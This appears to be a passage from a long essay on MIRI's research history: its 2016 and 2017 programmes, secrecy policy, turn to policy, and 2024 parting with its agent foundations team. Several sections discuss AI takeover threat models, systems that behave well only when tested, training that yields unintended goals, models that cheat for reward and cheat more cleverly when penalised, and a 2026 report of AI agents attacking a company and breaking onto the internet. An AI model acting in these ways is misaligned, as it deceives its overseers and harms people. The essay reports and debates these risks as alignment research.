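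Soares's account supports Dewey on this point. He held that one person can pass deconfusion on to another, as happened with the mathematics of infinity. Yet he reported that people who had read MIRI's papers often deeply misunderstood why MIRI had written them. He compared the research to the laboratory notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which helped few people until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations. The comparison may be apt, but researchers with an unsuccessful theory could make it too. By 2018 the understanding that MIRI claimed had not spread far beyond the people who produced it. By MIRI's own standard, that counts against the results, or at least against how well MIRI had explained them.

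Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, gave a kinder verdict in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, calling the agent foundations team a clear success for its time. This was his personal opinion, given in a discussion about donations to his employer, but it means at least one person at MIRI still thought well of the team's work after MIRI had parted with the team.

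## What was the undisclosed programme of 2017, and how did it end?

MIRI tried twice in two years to widen its research beyond agent foundations. In 2016 it published an agenda on machine learning, a subject in which Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had too little experience. In 2017 it began the engineering programme whose technical details it kept private. Soares declared that programme largely a failure at the end of 2020.

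### The 2016 agenda on machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, would spend most of their time on machine learning for at least a year. In August MIRI (2016) called this the biggest change to its research plans. It would now divide its time between agent foundations and the new machine learning agenda, which Taylor led.

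MIRI intended the agenda for a future in which powerful AI arrived soon and its builders used methods not much more principled than today's deep learning, as a staff member explained in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*. In a 2016 talk, published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor asked: if future general AI has much in common with present machine learning systems, how could people make sure that it does what they intend?

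*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas around two obstacles: specifying the right objective, and building systems that avoid side effects and bad behaviour when the objective is slightly wrong.

One of the eight problems was how to train a system to notice ambiguous cases and tell people about them. If a program is trained to tell wolves from dogs and every wolf in its training photographs stands on snow, the photographs leave open whether "wolf" means the animal or the snow, so a dog on snow is ambiguous. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) places this problem among three concerning systems with little autonomy, which act on their users' short-term preferences. Another of the eight was how to give a system a goal about the world itself. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows a clean floor can do equally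 well by covering the camera.

MIRI also explained how the eight problems related to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda that Amodei and Olah led at Google Brain in the same year. For a short time, MIRI and researchers at a large laboratory were listing problems about the same kind of system.

MIRI did not announce that it had dropped the agenda. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares predicted only limited progress that year on error tolerance and value specification, which covered most of the agenda's work. By December 2017, MIRI was listing most of the agenda's problems under one of four headings of agent foundations.

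Taylor, who stressed that she was not speaking for MIRI, explained that progress had been slow and that her most concrete work, on ambiguous cases, looked in retrospect like a dead end. She had officially led the agenda but mostly worked on other things, including logical induction and why Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. She thought this had been the right choice, though it had made the official story somewhat misleading.

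She mainly blamed the difficulty of the machine learning problems. She had chosen them because they seemed important and might be solvable, but she had no strong intuition about what a solution would look like. Researchers working on logical uncertainty had been able to form such an intuition before they found logical induction, because it was plausible that some method would work in the very long run. The machine learning problems were also closer to the whole alignment problem, so its hardest parts, such as specifying goals about the world, were clearly visible.

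Taylor also noticed that the problems did not suit pure theory, because there was no clear mathematical standard for a solution. She could not even tell whether the problem of goals about the world had a precise mathematical statement. She preferred theory to experiment, which she called a personal bias. The 2016 agenda therefore covered the same subject as the wider field but with different methods. Experimenters might have counted a trained system that flagged the dog on snow as a partial result, but Taylor was looking for something more like a theorem and did not find one to prove.

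MIRI's change of mind about timelines makes the end of its 2016 agenda more puzzling. In 2017 its senior staff concluded that powerful AI would probably come sooner than they had thought, citing growing investment and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten the best human players without any large conceptual advance. They still gave a medium-to-high probability to powerful AI not existing by 2035. But MIRI wrote that shorter timelines made powerful AI more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time, which was the case the 2016 agenda addressed.

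MIRI instead looked for an alternative to the machine learning methods of the time. Soares argued in 2018 that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, powerful AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. On that view, work on such AI would not save anyone, however likely it was to be built. The view may be wrong, but it explains why a shorter deadline did not push MIRI towards the wider field's methods.

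### What MIRI set out to build

The new programme grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun its predecessor around 2015. When Soares described the new programme in November 2018, he named three broad themes but gave no technical details.

One theme was a new foundation for optimisation, to replace gradient descent. When developers train a neural network, they choose a measure of error, and gradient descent adjusts the network's numbers to reduce it. Nobody chooses how the network does its task. Soares compared this to evolution, which selected for "propagate your genes" and produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. People's goals only correlated with what evolution selected for. He feared that developers could train a powerful AI to pursue one thing and get one that pursued another.

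MIRI hoped to find a method that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but produce systems people could understand and direct. It did not aim to match machine learning in speed or convenience. Soares conceded that there were many shallow or doomed ways to attempt this, and that the methods under study would not be classifying images any time soon.

Rob Bensinger (2018) shared the update on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, where two readers raised doubts about this theme. One suspected that any system able to recognise cats must be very complicated, whatever method produces it, so a new foundation would not by itself make it readable. He suggested building it instead from reusable parts, each about the size of a human thought. The other thought MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimisation". Machine learning researchers use it for finding the highest or lowest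 value of a function, while MIRI also used it for an agent that changes the world to suit its preferences. He doubted that the two have much in common. Soares had already admitted that he could not explain "optimisation" without risking nonsense, and took that as a reason for the research. It also meant that MIRI was seeking new foundations for something it could not yet define.

The second theme was to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent, so that people could follow the reasoning itself. Early AI researchers wrote explicit symbols and rules. These were readable but never handled the messy real world well. Neural networks handle it far better, but their reasoning is spread over huge numbers of adjustable values. MIRI wanted readable reasoning without returning to the older approach. The last theme was to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet tried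 out on a computer.

For the programme, MIRI built software to test its researchers' intuitions, and infrastructure to repeat the tests quickly. It wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language in which programmers state what kind of thing each part of a program accepts and returns, and the compiler checks that the parts fit together. Type theory, the branch of logic behind such checks, also treats a program as a kind of proof. Soares promised recruits clear feedback from questions such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?"

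Those questions show that MIRI had moved only part of the way towards the experimenters. It now built things, tested them and tried again, but it used its software mainly to test whether its own ideas held together, whereas a laboratory that trains language models tests how a system behaves. The aim was still deconfusion. Soares said that anyone who was not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory would probably not like the new work either, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it.

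The programme also made it easier for MIRI to hire. Agent foundations had needed what Soares called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. MIRI also had more money than before, so it could afford to grow. In 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually let them attack every basic problem in aligning an AI that performs limited tasks.

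### Why MIRI kept its results internal

In 2017 MIRI said it would keep its exploratory work private until at least late that year and then reconsider. In 2018 it made nondisclosure the default for most of its research, usually making exceptions only when it expected disclosure to have a specific safety benefit.

MIRI feared that understanding alignment better might also help people build more capable AI. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper limit for each number, which shows how large the error can be but does not make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like interval arithmetic, he wanted to spread them widely. Probability theory cannot sort pictures on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. He could not tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and he thought finding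 out could take years.

This worry is strongest if powerful AI is far off, because a new theory would then have time to influence it. MIRI's other main reason, that it was in a hurry, is stronger the sooner powerful AI arrives. Soares held both because people at MIRI disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

He also said that researchers would flinch from ideas that might be dangerous, because they had not yet worked out the consequences. Researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. MIRI relied on these reports and offered no comparison of what open and closed groups produced.

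Writing for outsiders also took time and attention. Taylor had come to a related view when she looked back on the 2016 agenda. She had once thought it a strength that outsiders could understand the agenda. She now thought that people outside alignment research were worse at telling good work from bad, so requiring research to be understandable would favour worse work. She still judged understandability weakly beneficial overall.

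Soares said MIRI was not trying to influence or build the field, and he thought most safety-minded research elsewhere was already doing that in some form. One LessWrong reader found the nondisclosure policy sensible for a group that wanted only research progress, but very bad for building a field. Another recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people cannot freely discuss how to prevent an attack because the discussion could give an attacker ideas.

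### What secrecy cost

Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and other scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would bring social friction and extra administration.

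MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about slowing others down. It expected to face the nondisclosure policy's other drawbacks in full, but Soares still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI until 2024, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research and that, in his impression, this slows it down significantly, though he noted that some at MIRI disagreed. He also could not see how the secret work would affect the world. The idea was always that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. In 2018 Soares had mentioned some possibilities, such as passing results to selected groups or waiting until a trustworthy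 project asked.

Demski had just lost his job when he wrote this, and he was describing an impression. He still thought that some work, roughly that on dangerous AI capabilities, should remain private. His account is useful because he published more than most of his colleagues and so knew both ways of working. It also shows that the policy applied beyond the engineering programme. MIRI (2020) confirmed that it kept most of its other research private too, and that its public work was not representative of the whole.

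Outsiders could also no longer follow MIRI's progress through its yearly forecasts and grades. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported that more of the year's work had stayed private than Garrabrant, who led agent foundations, had expected. He graded the published work below his forecast in three of five categories: decision theory, how an agent models a world that contains it, and how an agent delegates to a successor. MIRI warned that these grades did not reflect its overall progress. It then stopped publishing forecasts because it could not predict which work it would disclose.

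LessWrong readers had named some of the people the policy would harm. A doctoral student who planned a dissertation on AI systems that limit their own impact feared duplicating what MIRI already knew. Another reader argued that somebody who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its work, and that even rough notes would help. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* later suggested that people hesitate to propose strange new ideas because they imagine that MIRI has already tried something similar, failed, and not written it up. This is one person's guess about other people's motives, but it identifies a harm that MIRI had not listed, the loss of its negative results.

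The 2018 policy was supposed to let researchers think freely in private, but a later project led by Soares raises doubts about how freely they could talk to each other. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a participant reported that Soares kept most of his own detailed ideas about AI from the team because they were too close to insights about building more capable systems. Soares thought that good researchers could manage without them and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. The participant considered the group overly cautious. Most of the team were beginners, so Soares may have been more open with experienced colleagues.

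The feared shortage of money did not come immediately. MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020, both because it had received so much support that year and because it wanted to wait until its plans were firmer.

The policy did not stop all publication either. MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger published steadily in 2020. His largest project compared 11 proposals for using the methods of the time to build safe advanced AI. He also worked on safety through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their claims. While still an intern, he had written "Risks from Learned Optimization" with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. The paper explains how training can produce a system with goals of its own, which was the danger behind Soares's comparison with evolution. So MIRI could openly discuss its reasons for worry and employ somebody who studied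 the wider field's approaches, while keeping private mainly the alternatives it hoped to build.

### From steady progress to failure

MIRI's public reports on the programme became gradually less optimistic. In November 2018 Soares was excited by how its strands had begun to connect. In its review of that year, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but significantly slower than it would have liked, which it attributed partly to the usual difficulties of developing software. In December 2019 it again reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it described progress as limited, and its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach.

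When Soares declared the programme largely a failure, he did not know why it had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have done the work badly, that the subject might be too hard, or that the theory behind it might be flawed.

If the programme failed because of poor execution, a better team could still pursue the idea. A flawed theory should warn others away, while a subject that was simply too hard would suggest that nobody could finish in time. MIRI leaned at least partly towards poor execution, since many there, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought they might rescue the projects by correcting mistakes in their approach. Outsiders could not check this because MIRI had published no designs or experiments from the programme. The secrecy was meant to speed up the research, but it also kept other researchers from learning much from its failure.

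Soares wrote that MIRI stopped partly because it was moving too slowly, given when it expected powerful AI and how hard it thought alignment was. Because the field was working to a deadline, a slow enough project was worth giving up for one with a real chance of influencing the first powerful systems. A research group with thirty years to spare might have continued despite the same results. But the deadline doesn't explain why the concrete results were weak, and the disappointment with them was already a year old.

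Leaving Berkeley may have hastened the decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many MIRI researchers went to live together in quieter, more rural places. MIRI reported that coordination there felt faster and that researchers put more effort into experiments on the most important questions, and changed direction more often as a result. It described the move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes. This suggests that the staff gave up the programme after testing their ideas harder, though MIRI did not describe the tests.

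Some of the people who had worked on the programme left MIRI because it was turning away from the work that suited them. Others stayed to try to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI had no replacement for the programme ready, and considered supporting several unrelated approaches at once, committing to a new one, or carrying theories from the programme into later plans.

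Sabien, the MIRI employee who called agent foundations a success, also described a "research push of 2020/2021", an ambitious project for many people based on a speculative idea. He said it was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. This sounds like the 2017 programme, which Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) also calls a "research push". The dates fit badly, however, because MIRI announced in December 2020 that it was moving away from the programme. Sabien may have misremembered the years or meant the last part of the work, but he may also have meant one of the other research ideas MIRI was exploring in 2021. It is unclear which work he meant, so his verdict cannot be used as evidence about the 2017 programme.

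### What MIRI did not give up in 2020

Some readers took Soares's statement to mean that MIRI was abandoning agent foundations, and one described it online as giving up the current approach to the subject. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that it was scaling back the directions begun in 2017, not the projects linked to agent foundations. The reader explained that he had used the term broadly, for any research into the basic nature of agency, which included the 2017 programme. Bensinger used it for work on the 2014 agenda or the closely related problems of embedded agency. MIRI had adopted the name partly to distinguish that work from the 2016 machine learning agenda.

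MIRI's own report for 2020 supports Bensinger. The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism. But the cutbacks that followed also affected agent foundations. MIRI (2024) says that it began cutting back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021.

Losing confidence in their own alternative to gradient descent did not make MIRI's research leaders more confident in attempts to align the systems that gradient descent produces. They remained quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen, and they expected that whatever they tried next would not resemble the directions popular outside MIRI.

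## Why did MIRI turn to policy and part with its agent foundations team?

MIRI ended 2020 without a main line of research. Over the next two years, its leaders wrote about why they expected AI to end in disaster and why they had little confidence in anyone's plan to prevent it, including their own earlier plans. Their arguments explain why MIRI did not turn to experimental work when its engineering programme failed, but they explain less well why it later let its theorists go, because the case against relying on experiments was also a case for theory.

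### Pessimism in public

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long written conversations between Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers, including Ngo and Christiano. Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope that part of his picture was wrong, and prepare to take advantage if it was.

Ngo explored whether people could get scientific ideas and plans from an AI that had no goals of its own. Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in the planning itself. He argued that a system able to solve a very hard problem has to foresee obstacles and find ways around them, including people who might interfere, so it makes little difference whether the system acts on the plan or hands it to someone else. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how quickly AI would advance. Christiano expected AI to transform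 the economy over some years, with each generation of systems fairly similar to the one before, while Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump more likely. If Christiano is right, the last harmless systems will closely resemble the first dangerous ones, and people can learn a lot about the dangerous systems by studying the harmless ones.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds from one in a million counts for as much as doubling them from one in a thousand. By this measure, work can be worth doing even if it will almost certainly fail, and nobody needs to assume a difficulty away to make a plan look worthwhile. Because he posted it on April Fools' Day, readers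 were unsure how seriously to take him, and even someone defending MIRI's honesty later called the post needlessly confusing. Bourgon did not count it among MIRI's strategy updates, but in 2024 he repeated its serious point that it would be a mistake either to give up or to pile up optimistic assumptions.

### Why experiments on weak systems might mislead

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of his argument in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as broadly capable as a person. He would have accepted a powerful system without proofs or perfect goals, as long as it carried out one decisive task with less than an even chance of killing a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all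 the simple methods that turn out to work. But he worried that nobody could discover those methods by trial and error in time.

Developers can train a system by correcting its mistakes only if they survive those mistakes. Once a system can overpower them, they cannot use this method to teach it not to, because they would not be able to correct the first serious failure. They have to train and test it while it is weak or confined, and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions they have never tested.

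Yudkowsky gave several reasons why alignment that works on weaker systems might not carry over to more capable ones. A system with no chance of getting rid of its operators provides no evidence of what it would do if it had a good chance. A system that understands it is being tested has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. A rapid gain in ability could also break many safeguards at once.

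Soares's most general reason was a difference between beliefs and goals. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so its errors show up in new situations as well as old ones. A wrong goal isn't exposed in this way, because a system can pursue it successfully even if it leads to approved behaviour in every training case and to something else outside them. So as a system improves, its abilities should extend to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour does. Soares called the point at which abilities get far ahead the "sharp left turn".

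In July 2022 Soares went through other researchers' plans and asked what each would do about this problem. He concluded that most missed it or assumed it away. He was kinder to some MIRI-supported theorists, including Garrabrant and Kosoy, who he thought had identified real confusions about how thinking works.

Kosoy was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In an online exchange that year, she argued that an agent's utility function, a numerical ranking of the outcomes it prefers, is a natural concept that should have a fairly short mathematical definition. An AI might then work out what people want by identifying the programs, including human minds, that were running in the world before anyone switched it on, so harming or deceiving people afterwards would not change the answer. Yudkowsky replied that developers would have to extract human preferences from data gathered while the system was still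 safe, then rely on them in situations far outside that data, and that the system could fool its human judges. Kosoy expected people to make a lot of progress on alignment before they knew how to build AGI. Her research made sense if there was time for that, but Yudkowsky no longer believed there was.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered "AGI Ruin" two weeks later in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He shared much of its pessimism. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control away from people, and there might be no consensus about the danger until it was already serious. He also accepted that developers must succeed the first time they run a system that could take over.

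However, Christiano thought people could learn a great deal before that point. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, and they can set standards they cannot yet meet, such as explaining what a network is doing. But nothing forces a company to meet those standards before it builds a more capable system. In his view, this makes it much harder for institutions to behave well but does not make the scientific problem much harder.

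Christiano also rejected the comparison with evolution, which Soares had used in 2018 to argue that training can produce unintended goals. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits, at least in the range of situations people face now. He expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

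Christiano's remaining objection was that Yudkowsky seemed to base his confidence that alignment is so hard largely on his own experience of working on it. Few people had ever tried to solve alignment, and Christiano thought MIRI would probably be unable to solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. If he was right, MIRI's failures are weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

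By November 2026 Christiano too thought that developers should probably slow down immediately. In a series of lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His evidence was that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. This supports his 2022 claim that people can observe alignment failures before any system can take over. But he warned that nobody can yet rely on any of the available fixes.

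Christiano's main example was an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. He thought it had followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt. But the agents had not come to see people as obstacles or aimed at full control. Yudkowsky would expect those steps only in a more capable system, so the incident does not settle their disagreement.

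### No research direction worth the main bet

MIRI's leaders applied a similar standard to their own organisation's research. In 2022 Bensinger explained that MIRI would make sure somebody funded any idea that offered even a "tiny scrap of hope", whether at MIRI or elsewhere, but would put everything it had into an idea only if it offered significant hope, as it had done with the 2017 programme. MIRI knew of no idea that met that higher standard, so its researchers were following whatever lines they saw fit.

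Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. This surprised a reader, to whom logical induction and the new decision theories had looked like research still in progress. Bensinger replied that the work was still producing results, but too slowly for its leaders to think that humanity's survival might depend on it. This was his own understanding, which neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had reviewed. He added that a wider group of research leaders had made the judgement, giving a lot of weight to the two men's views.

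He still thought trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that the field could later move to whichever one worked best. So although MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their own research, MIRI changed its mind about policy only after seeing how the public reacted to AI in 2023.

### Policy first

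For years MIRI had planned to reach safety through AI itself. It reasoned that humanity needed a long, stable period to decide what future it wanted, and that somebody first had to end the period in which any careless group could build a catastrophic AI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to build an aligned AI with only the abilities needed for a few decisive tasks. Its developers would have to understand how it worked, so MIRI's research aimed to steer the field towards designs that people could understand. Although nobody had made much technical progress, MIRI had much more hope in this plan than in an international agreement, which seemed very hard to achieve.

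Bourgon wrote in his January 2024 strategy update that this comparison had reversed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, impressed some at MIRI more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic about how much time was left. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years, with a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about public communication.

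In early 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and the reaction surprised MIRI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Later in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

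MIRI's three objectives were to make an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI more likely, to explain its views candidly to a wide audience, and to continue a range of research, some of it in support of the other two. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. In a follow-up on communications, MIRI (2024) put its objective more bluntly, saying it aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

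According to a note to the January update, Yudkowsky and Soares had an objection to the research beyond the shortage of time. They thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. Bourgon reported that others at MIRI had different levels of hope in this plan. Readers who discussed the update also disagreed. One thought that mind uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI probably only a few years away.

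Some readers also doubted that an organisation that had hired for technical ability could become an effective advocate. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but succeed in discouraging people from technical research. That prediction is hard to test, since many other things have affected how many people go into alignment research. Other readers had wanted MIRI to make this change for some time.

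### The parting of June 2024

In the January update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team to communicate its results better, with no hint that any researchers would leave. Five months later, MIRI announced in its newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers.

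MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and "sponsored" it, had turned to other priorities. As AI advanced rapidly, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which MIRI would receive and administer money for a group with no legal body of its own. The team would then have relied on donations reserved for it, as AI Impacts, a small research group, already did. The leaders decided that parting made the most sense, and MIRI thanked the team for "stellar work" on one of the most important problems that humanity faces.

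MIRI did not explain why it rejected the alternatives. Its stated reason also does not explain the timing well, since MIRI had already cited both rapid AI progress and pessimism about technical work in January. Bensinger had spoken in 2022 of a wider research leadership, but in the announcement MIRI named only Soares and Yudkowsky as having lost hope in this type of work.

### Wrong, too slow or out of place

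Accounts of the parting often merge the claims that the theory was wrong, that it was too slow, and that it no longer fitted MIRI. The evidence differs greatly from claim to claim.

MIRI's leaders did not say that the theory was wrong. The praise in the announcement is weak evidence of their views, because organisations usually speak well of departing staff. Bensinger's 2022 explanation is better evidence, since he was answering a reader who had asked why the leaders were discouraged. In his written statement for the Senate forum, Bourgon said MIRI still hoped that alignment was solvable in principle and would eventually be solved by a large research effort that might take generations. This does not show that agent foundations was the right approach. Outside critics such as Dewey had always doubted that such theories would apply to real systems, and MIRI's leaders may have continued to disagree.

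MIRI's official reason was that the work was too slow. In December 2024, it wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the larger field, so it evidently did not think that experimenters were succeeding where its theorists had failed. "Too slow" could mean that the work only needed more time, or that it was beyond the researchers' abilities, in which case more time might not help. Bourgon's statement to the Senate fits the first meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people should become smarter before they attempt alignment is closer to the second, and the team depended on their opinions.

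The claim that the team no longer fitted MIRI rests more on inference. The slowness of the work can explain why MIRI would not fund it, but not why MIRI refused to host a group that others would fund. Sabien later concluded from MIRI's history that projects there only have a chance when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owns them. This may help explain the refusal, since agent foundations no longer had such an owner among the leadership. Several outsiders thought separation would be healthier. One had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that it would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda than staying in an organisation that had no hope in its work. Another pointed out that donors who disliked MIRI's politics might still support the mathematics.

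Most plausibly, the team lost its two sponsors because of the deadline, and MIRI then parted with the team because its way of organising research made the team depend on them. Another institution might have kept a small group of theorists as a hedge even if its leaders were pessimistic. Universities often do this, because a professor's job does not depend on whether the head of the university finds the research promising.

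### What a pause would be for

A reader of the announcement asked why MIRI, given its own plan, would not at least host research on problems that somebody has to solve before AI development can resume. MIRI wants a pause in development, and the benefit of a pause is that people can use the extra time. The reader knew that MIRI's leaders hope for more intelligent humans but thought the objection still held, since those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

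Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more directions in future. It was open to any promising project, he wrote, whether or not it was alignment work and whether or not its value depended on a pause. But he said MIRI's leaders together did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He personally thought it good that the work existed.

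This answers the charge that MIRI had abandoned alignment on principle, but it does not explain why a long pause would not improve the prospects of agent foundations. MIRI's stated reason was that results would not arrive in time, and a successful halt would provide more time. The leaders could reply that a halt is unlikely, so MIRI should spend its effort on making one happen, or that today's researchers would fail even with the extra years. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hold the second view, which makes the refusal much easier to understand.

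Another reader objected that the value of a delay is the number of years gained multiplied by the rate of useful insights about alignment, so a year without progress is worth nothing. He argued that focusing entirely on a pause makes sense only if the pause is nearly complete and has no fixed end. MIRI wants such a pause, but a shorter or less complete one seems more likely, and theory that is ready for use would then be worth more. However, the formula leaves out other uses of time, such as building institutions or enhancing human intelligence.

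Anthropic's case for a pause does depend on research. In its June 2026 update, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI welcomed a post in which Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, so that society and alignment research could keep up.

### MIRI since the parting

MIRI's technical governance team took over much of the role that alignment research had played. It studies what a halt to dangerous AI development would involve and how governments could verify one. The team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four possible futures, including one in which governments regulate AI lightly, much as they do now, and another in which countries use sabotage and the threat of it to slow each other down. The team found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every future except the one in which the world builds an off switch and halts dangerous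 development.

The team then drafted the agreement that such a halt would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. Judging when the risk of extinction had passed would require an understanding of alignment that nobody yet has, so the agreement would give agent foundations, or whatever replaces it, a practical use.

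Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public. It appeared in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Clara Collier, reviewing it in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that AI had changed completely since Yudkowsky first made his case, but his conclusions had not changed at all. Today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and she suggested that this might make them less dangerous than he had feared. Sabien replied that the case had never depended on a particular type of AI. He argued that a chess player cannot predict a far stronger program's moves but can predict that it will win. In his view, neural networks make things worse, because developers grow them and do not understand how they work. Another critic answered that the dispute depended on how similar neural networks are to human thought.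 An argument that applies to every kind of AI can survive changes in technology, but findings about any particular kind can do little to correct it.

Before the book came out, MIRI had also published a free introduction to the danger, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Soares and Yudkowsky. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, described incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out onto the internet and attacked other companies.

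Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame that today's systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install fume hoods, which help but do not make the elixir of immortality work. He proposes a political solution. Training a frontier system takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so he wants the United States and China to treat those chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) describes the book as the point at which he gave up on the technical route. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50% and would halt the training of general-purpose systems but continue narrower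 work, such as AI for cancer research.

In its fundraiser at the end of 2025, MIRI said it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. It also described its governance team and a communications team of about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. In June 2026 MIRI reported on a new daily service of AI news and commentary, several translations of the book, an opinion article calling for a global halt and six papers by the governance team for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. It reported no new alignment research of its own.

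## How did empirical work come to dominate alignment research?

When MIRI parted with its theorists in 2024, most alignment researchers elsewhere were running experiments on trained models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post, estimates that technical AI safety employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Only eight of them worked at organisations that specialise in agent foundations.

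### Who works on what

The writer listed about 70 organisations and gave each a founding year and a single category. To estimate staff, the writer looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then settled on what the writer called an intuitive guess. These are the totals by category for organisations still active in 2025:

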